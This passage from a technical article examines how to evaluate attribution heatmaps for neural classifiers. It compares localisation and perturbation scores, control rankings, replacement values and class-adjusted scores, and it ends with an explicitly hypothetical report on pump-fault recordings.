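| Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved, and so did insertion, but deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap with tumours should not count as evidence of greater faithfulness.

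The insertion and deletion results may not contradict each other. The areas under both curves rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. This could have happened without any change in how well the heatmaps ranked pixels, if the CGC network gave the target class a slightly higher probability on altered scans, whichever pixels were missing. The changes are also smaller than the standard deviations across the five test sets, which were 0.06 to 0.07.

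The results for individual tumour types fit the same explanation. On the ordinary network, the insertion and deletion scores were 0.96 and 0.69 for meningiomas, 0.81 and 0.39 for gliomas, and 0.43 and 0.07 for pituitary tumours. The pituitary heatmaps were therefore the best of the three by deletion and the worst by insertion, probably because the network tends to label altered scans as meningiomas and seldom as pituitary tumours.

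The localisation score isn't decisive either. The peak of the ordinary network's heatmap fell inside the tumour in only 7% of the pituitary scans, although the network classified about 95% of them correctly. The heatmaps may be poor, or the network may be using something other than the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, can predict the tumour type in this dataset. If the network used such information, a faithful heatmap would have a low localisation score. Small tumours would also lower the score, since neither localisation measure corrects for size.

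The study compares different networks, so it can't separate a better heatmap from a network that relies more on the tumour. It also used one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed, so training the same networks again might change the differences.

### A central blob that localises well

An attribution can get a good localisation score without using the model. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods for video classifiers and included a control called Centre, which assigns the same central blob to every clip, regardless of the network.

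Trędowicz and colleagues measured localisation on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes drawn around the hands and objects. The table shows how often the highest attribution in a frame fell inside a box, and how well the top quarter of the attribution overlapped the boxes. The last column is a perturbation score for the same network and dataset, the insertion area minus the deletion area, computed by altering patches within each frame. MambaLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this type of network, Layer-CAM combines feature maps with gradients, and READ is the method they propose.

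| Attribution | Peak inside a box | Overlap with boxes | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.031 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.281 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.451 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.364 |

The blob matches integrated gradients on peaks. On overlap, it beats integrated gradients and almost matches READ. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that the blob does well because the annotated objects tend to appear near the centre of the picture. Its perturbation score, however, is well below those of all four real methods.

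The localisation score accurately reflects the blob's coverage of the objects, but that coverage isn't evidence that the blob describes the network. Among the four real methods, overlap and the perturbation score give the same ranking, so they seriously disagree only about the control.

How well such a control scores depends on the dataset. Trędowicz and colleagues also used instructional videos in which annotators had marked the start and end of each step of a task. The blob's highest-ranked frame fell inside the marked step in only 7% of these clips, compared with 44% to 52% for random attributions. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports a similar problem with graphs, where choosing random nodes or edges is enough to recover the known explanation in some benchmarks. Planting features at random positions, as Baer and colleagues did, prevents a fixed attribution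 from scoring well.

### Making the truth more certain

Setting a network's weights by hand gives the most certain mask, but the network may not resemble any that people use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation based only on designed networks might be biased, so they use theirs to reject attribution methods. A method that fails on one designed network can't be faithful for all networks of that kind, but passing proves very little.

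Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) proposed a compromise in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and disconnected parts of the network so that only one cell could affect the score for a given class. Any attribution to another cell is then certainly wrong, no matter how the network was trained, because no path connects that cell's pixels to the score.

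Some attribution methods pass this test automatically. The gradient of the score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so plain gradients and integrated gradients assign it zero. Occlusion also assigns it zero, because covering the pixel does not change the score.

Grad-CAM can fail because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image. Suppose a feature map has two positions in the connected cell and two in a disconnected cell. The gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the map's weight is their average, 0.5. If the feature map's values are 2, 2, 4 and 4, the heatmap is 1, 1, 2 and 2. Two-thirds of the attribution then lies in a cell that cannot affect the score.

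Disconnecting cells also protects the perturbation test from one kind of error, because replacing pixels in a disconnected cell can't change the class's raw score, however strange the altered image looks. The test should still use the raw score, since converting it to a probability brings in the other classes' scores, which depend on other cells.

The mask covers a whole photograph, so this certainty doesn't extend to which pixels in the connected cell the network uses. An attribution that highlights the grass therefore gets the same score as one that highlights the cow. The test can rule out impossible attributions but can't choose between possible ones. The network also differs from an ordinary one, in which any part of the image may affect any class.

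Planted data allow a finer test if the experimenter checks which features the trained network uses as well as how accurate it is. For Zhang and colleagues' images, one could pair the central object from one class with the edge object from another. A network that uses only the edge object would always predict that object's class. Both kinds of object would have appeared in training, but not in this combination.

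### Finding the source of a disagreement

The first thing to check is whether the model uses the region in the mask. With planted data, an evaluator can recreate an input with the same noise but without the planted feature, or with the other class's feature in its place. If neither version changes the output, the mask doesn't describe what the model needs for that prediction. The model may rely on something else, or there may be a second cue outside the mask. If only the other class's feature changes the output, the model may predict the original class by default. Changing parts of the feature separately shows whether the model uses all of it.

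One should also vary the background while keeping the planted feature fixed. If the output changes, the model uses something outside the mask. For the network that ignored the central objects, these checks would show that the mask was wrong.

If the mask passes, one can use the perturbation method to score it as an oracle mask, together with a random ranking and the mask's exact reverse. The perturbation score is unreliable for that model if it is higher for either of these than for the oracle, or if the highest-scoring of the three changes with the replacement value. An attribution that scores slightly higher than the oracle may simply rank the elements within the mask better, since they can matter to different degrees.

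A high localisation score also needs a control. If a central blob or a random selection scores almost as well as the attribution, the high score is weak evidence that the attribution reflects the model, even when the mask is correct.

A disagreement between the scores counts against the attribution when the model uses the whole masked region and little else, the oracle mask scores well under several replacement values, and the attribution still misses the region. The attribution's perturbation score may then be high because it found a few influential elements, even though it missed the rest. If the attribution covers the region but gets a low perturbation score, it may have ranked the elements inside the region in the wrong order.

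The check on the mask is harder with real data because nobody can recreate the same scan without the tumour. Researchers can fill in the outlined area with plausible healthy tissue, but a network might respond to flaws in the filling. Akter and colleagues did not report such a test, so their results don't show whether the low localisation scores for pituitary tumours come from inaccurate heatmaps or from a network that relies on other parts of the scan.

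## What claims can a perturbation score support when no ground truth exists?

When researchers have no mask, whether a perturbation score is enough depends on what they want to claim.

Suppose an attribution method gets a degradation score of 0.4 on a test set, with zeros as the replacement value. That is evidence that the model's output depends on the highest-ranked inputs, and it would remain so whatever a mask showed. Stronger claims need more evidence:

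| Claim | Evidence needed besides a good score |
|---|---|
| The model's output depends on the highest-ranked inputs when zeros replace them | None, if random rankings score clearly lower |
| The output depends on those inputs whatever replaces them | Similar results with several replacement values |
| Method A ranks the inputs better than method B for this model | The same order with several replacement values, and a sign that the score can recognise a correct ranking |
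| Attributions are better for class A than for class B | A sign that equally good attributions would score the same in both classes |
| The method found the features that distinguish the classes | Known feature positions, or independent evidence about the data |

Even the claim of dependence covers only the highest-ranked inputs as a group, and only on average over the test set.

Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report the assumptions behind a heatmap or ranking, because neither has meaning without them. The same is true of a perturbation score. For example, other researchers can check the claim that "the output depends on these pixels when black replaces them", but they can't check it if it is shortened to "these pixels are important".

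### Rankings that should score badly

One easy check is to score rankings that don't depend on the model. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert et al.) adds three such dummies to nine real attribution methods: random values, an edge detector that ignores the network, and a central blob that is the same for every image. It ranks all twelve with six faithfulness scores, using 2,000 photographs with each of two networks and 2,000 small images with a third.

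None of the six scores consistently ranked all three dummy attributions badly. With ResNet-50, random values did well on pixel flipping and on its variant that removes whole patches. Another score, which checks whether the output rises steadily as more important pixels are added, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable score to rank every dummy near the bottom. This expectation is too strict for the blob and the edge detector. Photographers tend to centre their subject, so a central blob may describe a network better than a poor attribution method does. A good rank for random values is much harder to justify.

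For a single input, comparing an attribution with random rankings can be a simple significance test. An attribution no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of outscoring every one of 19 random rankings.

However, a random ranking of pixels is not a fair control for every heatmap. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient-based heatmaps, whose high values are scattered over many separate pixels, usually outscore the others. They therefore advise comparing only methods that produce similar maps. An easy control with the right texture is the method's heatmap for a different image. If this borrowed heatmap scores almost as well as the correct one, most of the score comes from the heatmap's texture or from the usual position of objects.

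### Several replacement values

Stassin and colleagues also repeated their tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the resulting rankings of the twelve heatmaps agreed. It is 1 when every pair of heatmaps keeps its order. τ stayed above 0.85 throughout only for the patch-based score. For pixel flipping, it was sometimes below 0.2, so at least 40% of the pairs changed order.

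A smaller example shows how to use such results. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) compares its method, Ra-NEM, with integrated gradients and with RISE, which averages random masks, weighting each by the model's output. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for one image classifier, ConvNeXt.

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
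|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Blur for insertion, zero for deletion | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |

Møller and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that the ranking appears stable. In the last row, however, which comes from their main comparison, integrated gradients outscores RISE. The results therefore support the claim that Ra-NEM scores higher than integrated gradients and RISE on this network, but not any claim about which of those two is better. The size of Ra-NEM's lead is also uncertain, since it ranges from 0.06 to more than 0.2 over RISE.

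Researchers should choose the replacement values before they see any results, and report all of them. Otherwise they can pick the ones that favour their method.

### Scores for each class

The class-adjusted score that Baer and colleagues reported for datasets such as FordA and Wafer lowers the mean when the two classes differ. Its full formula is:

DS_c(α) = mean DS − α·Δ, with Δ = ½·|DS₁ − DS₀|,

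where DS₀ and DS₁ are the average scores of the two classes and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The factor of ½ keeps Δ between 0 and 1, because two scores that run from −1 to 1 can differ by as much as 2.

For example, if a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, the mean and Δ are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0 when α = 1.

With two classes of equal size and α = 1, the adjusted score always equals the lower class score. This no longer holds when the classes differ in size. If 90% of the inputs belong to a class that scores 0 and the rest to a class that scores 1, the mean is 0.1 and the adjusted score is −0.4, although neither class has a negative score. Averaging the two class means with equal weight avoids this problem.

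With more than two classes, Δ is half the average score gap over all pairs of classes, which can hide a single low-scoring class. If six classes score 0.5 and a seventh scores 0, the mean is 0.43 and the adjusted score is 0.36. Reporting every class's score next to the adjusted one is therefore safer.

The penalty can't detect an error that affects both classes equally. If scattered replacements disrupt a network so much that a poor attribution scores 0.6 in each class, Δ is 0 and the adjusted score is still 0.6. If a model has so much redundant evidence that even a perfect attribution scores 0 in each class, the adjusted score is also 0.

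The penalty also does not show why a gap exists. Even a perfect attribution method would get an adjusted score of 0 if the replacement value happened to look like one of the classes. A large Δ is a reason to investigate but should not count as a measured fault in the attributions.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test a trait they cannot observe directly. They distinguish between a test's reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

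*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies reliability tests to scores that measure localisation in heatmaps, following an earlier proposal by Tomsett and co-authors. The paper arranges four photographs in a grid, two from the target class, and checks whether the attribution falls on those two. One of the scores, precision, is the share of the positive attribution that falls on them.

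They treated each grid as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. (It has nothing to do with the α in the class penalty.) These are the values for precision across eight methods:

| Photographs in the grid | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
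| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Random ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The ranking of methods was thus fairly consistent when the network could easily tell the classes apart, and close to random when it couldn't. Fresz and colleagues also tested whether the methods tended to score low on the same grids. For cats and cars, most correlations between the methods' scores were near zero. A low score from one method is therefore weak evidence that a grid is hard to explain in general.

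Another of their scores shows how reliability can be misleading. Sensitivity, used here in another sense, is the share of the attribution on the target photographs that is positive. On the grids of similar dogs with ResNet50, its α was 0.98, compared with 0.24 for precision on the same four methods. But some of these methods produce very few negative values, so they get a high sensitivity on every grid, wherever their attributions fall. The α was probably so high because the score was measuring how often each method gives positive values.

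Fresz and colleagues did not test perturbation scores, but the same procedure would work for them. A researcher can rank the methods on each test input, then compute α separately for each class and replacement value. If α is low, the averages may still rank the methods correctly, but the score would be too inconsistent for choosing an explanation for one patient or machine. Even a high α would not show that the score measures the right thing.

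### A synthetic stand-in for the real task

A researcher cannot run the oracle test on real data that lack a ground-truth mask, but can generate data that resemble the real task, train the same kind of network on them, and run the test there. On several graph datasets, this test showed that some scores rated the true explanation poorly.

The xaitimesynth package, which Baer presented in March 2026, generates such data for time series. It adds a class-specific pattern to a background and records the pattern's window as a mask. The background can be noise, a random walk, a trend or a seasonal cycle, and series with several channels can have different patterns in each. The package also accepts the user's own generating functions, so one could add patterns to real recordings. Users can save a dataset's definition in a text file so that others can generate the same data.

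The package calculates eight localisation scores but no perturbation scores, so the oracle test needs extra code. According to Baer's software comparison, the Time Interpret package has both kinds of score for time series but doesn't generate data.

A mask gives every step in the window the same value, but computing a perturbation score requires ranking the steps. One solution is to order the tied steps at random several times and average the scores. The researcher then repeats the oracle test for each class and each replacement value. If the oracle scores 0.5 in one class and 0.05 in the other, a similar gap in the real results is not evidence that the attributions for the second class are worse.

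The example in the package's paper may contain an unintended clue of the kind that Baer warns about. Class 0 contains a bell-shaped pulse and class 1 an oscillation, and the code standardises the series. The pulse raises the average of a series, while the oscillation leaves it almost unchanged. If the code standardises each series separately, and the pulse is as narrow relative to its window as in Baer and colleagues' earlier study, the background averages about −0.3 in class 0 and about 0 in class 1. A network could then partly separate the classes without using the window. Training a second network on the backgrounds alone would show how well they separate the classes.

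Even a clean stand-in dataset may not resemble the real task. Evidence in real recordings may be spread out or repeated, whereas a planted pattern usually sits in one window. The stand-in also needs its own trained network, which may respond to altered inputs differently from the network trained on the real task. ResNet and InceptionTime responded differently from each other even when trained on the same planted data.

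The test is more informative when the oracle fails, because a score that doesn't rate the right answer highly on simple data deserves little trust on harder data. If the oracle does well, this supports using the score on the real task only as far as the two tasks are alike.

### Attribution methods trained on the score

All these checks assume that nobody designed the attributions to do well on the score, but two methods published in 2026 produce attributions designed for this. In April, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHA, a network that learns to produce heatmaps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Ra-NEM, published in October, has the same goal.

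Ranking pixels gives a network no useful gradient to learn from, because a small change in an attribution usually leaves the order unchanged. To get around this, AHA uses a soft form of sorting in which a region can be partly removed, while Ra-NEM keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels at each training step and uses an approximate gradient.

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA with the ViT-B/32 classifier on a benchmark with outlined objects. They compared it with TIS and ViT-CX, which alter the input to find relevant regions, and with MDA, which also optimises insertion and deletion but starts afresh for each image. The next table combines those results with the perturbation scores for the same classifier.

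| Method | Optimises the score directly | Insertion minus deletion | Mean average precision | Overlap with objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | no | 0.439 | 0.705 | 0.586 |
| AHA | yes | 0.418 | 0.790 | 0.667 |
| MDA | yes | 0.397 | 0.796 | 0.702 |
| ViT-CX | no | 0.362 | 0.678 | 0.535 |

The two methods that optimise the perturbation score localise objects better than the two that don't, which is some evidence that training on insertion and deletion helps. But the score doesn't predict which method localises best, since TIS has the highest score and comes third on both localisation measures. Adjusting AHA to each test image in a few extra steps raises its score to 0.482, but Schinagl and colleagues give no localisation results for that version.

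AHA's good localisation may come from DINOv3 rather than from the classifier it explains. AHA builds its heatmaps from the features of this large pretrained vision network, which may already separate objects from their background. MDA localises slightly better without such a network, so DINOv3 is probably not the whole explanation. A decoder trained on the same features only to outline objects would be a useful control.

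In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on data in which every picture of sunglasses had a white circle, and its accuracy on pictures with the circle rose to 100%. AHA, which had learned to explain the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle appeared in its heatmap only during the extra steps, which run the retrained classifier. Without those steps, AHA uses only the image and the class label, so its heatmap stays the same when the classifier changes.

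Nobody has reported whether Ra-NEM's gains in perturbation score carry over to localisation. It scored highest on three of four networks and fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues found that it needed to alter less of the image than RISE or integrated gradients to change the predicted class, but this is another perturbation test. When they randomised the classifier's weights, the heatmaps changed almost completely, which they take as evidence that Ra-NEM doesn't just outline objects. However, Ra-NEM reads the classifier's internal features, so a decoder trained to outline objects from those features would probably also pass this test.

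A high perturbation score is weaker evidence of good localisation when the method was trained on that score, because training favours any ranking that raises it, whether or not the ranking localises features well. For example, if 80% of well-localised attributions and 10% of badly localised ones get a high score, a high score is eight times as likely for a well-localised attribution as for a badly localised one. If training raises these shares to 95% and 60%, it is only about 1.6 times as likely.

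Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular network, so they remove larger regions of varying size and penalise isolated peaks. They also call insertion and deletion "proxy measures" of explanation quality.

Whether MDA outscores TIS depends on the test settings. On the classifier ViT-B/16, MDA scores 0.624 and TIS scores 0.565 with the replacement values and images that MDA's developers use. When Schinagl and colleagues averaged over three replacement values and used all 50,000 validation images, MDA scored 0.456 and TIS scored 0.496.

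Training an attribution method on the score does not weaken the claim that the output depends on the pixels it ranks highest. If Ra-NEM's top-ranked pixels change the output on images it did not train on, the output does depend on them under the replacement used. Claims beyond this need a test that played no part in training. On ROAD, which fills in removed pixels differently, AHA scored slightly better than TIS (0.555 compared with 0.543). Planted features would be a more independent test.

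### A worked report

A hypothetical network uses vibration recordings to classify pump faults as either a worn bearing or cavitation (the formation of vapour bubbles in the liquid). Nobody has marked where either fault shows in the recordings. The developers use occlusion and integrated gradients to explain the network's predictions on 300 test recordings of each fault. They also plant two artificial patterns in recordings of healthy pumps, train another network of the same type on these recordings, and confirm that it uses the patterns.

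These are the invented degradation scores, with the oracle's scores taken from the artificial data:

| Replacement | Occlusion, bearing | Occlusion, cavitation | Integrated gradients, bearing | Integrated gradients, cavitation | Oracle, bearing | Oracle, cavitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
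| Interpolation | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Random rankings score between −0.03 and 0.04 on the same recordings, and heatmaps taken from other recordings score at most 0.08. With α = 1, the class-adjusted scores for occlusion are 0.04, 0.21 and 0.17.

A careless report might read: "Occlusion finds the signs of both faults and explains bearing wear better than cavitation." The evidence supports neither half of that sentence. It does support the following:

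For recordings of worn bearings, the network's confidence depends on the time steps that occlusion and integrated gradients rank highest. This held with all three replacement values, and random rankings and heatmaps from other recordings scored much lower. For cavitation, it held with noise and interpolation, but with zeros the scores were no higher than those of random rankings. The lower scores for cavitation do not show that its attributions are worse, because on artificial data the correct answer also scored lower for the class that stood in for cavitation, and only 0.05 with zeros. This comparison does not show that the attributions are equally good either, since real cavitation may differ from the artificial pattern. Occlusion scored higher with zeros and interpolation, and integrated gradients with noise, so these results give no firm reason to prefer one method. The highlighted steps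 show what this network responds to, which may not be where the fault is audible, so an engineer should examine the pump before relying on them to locate the fault.
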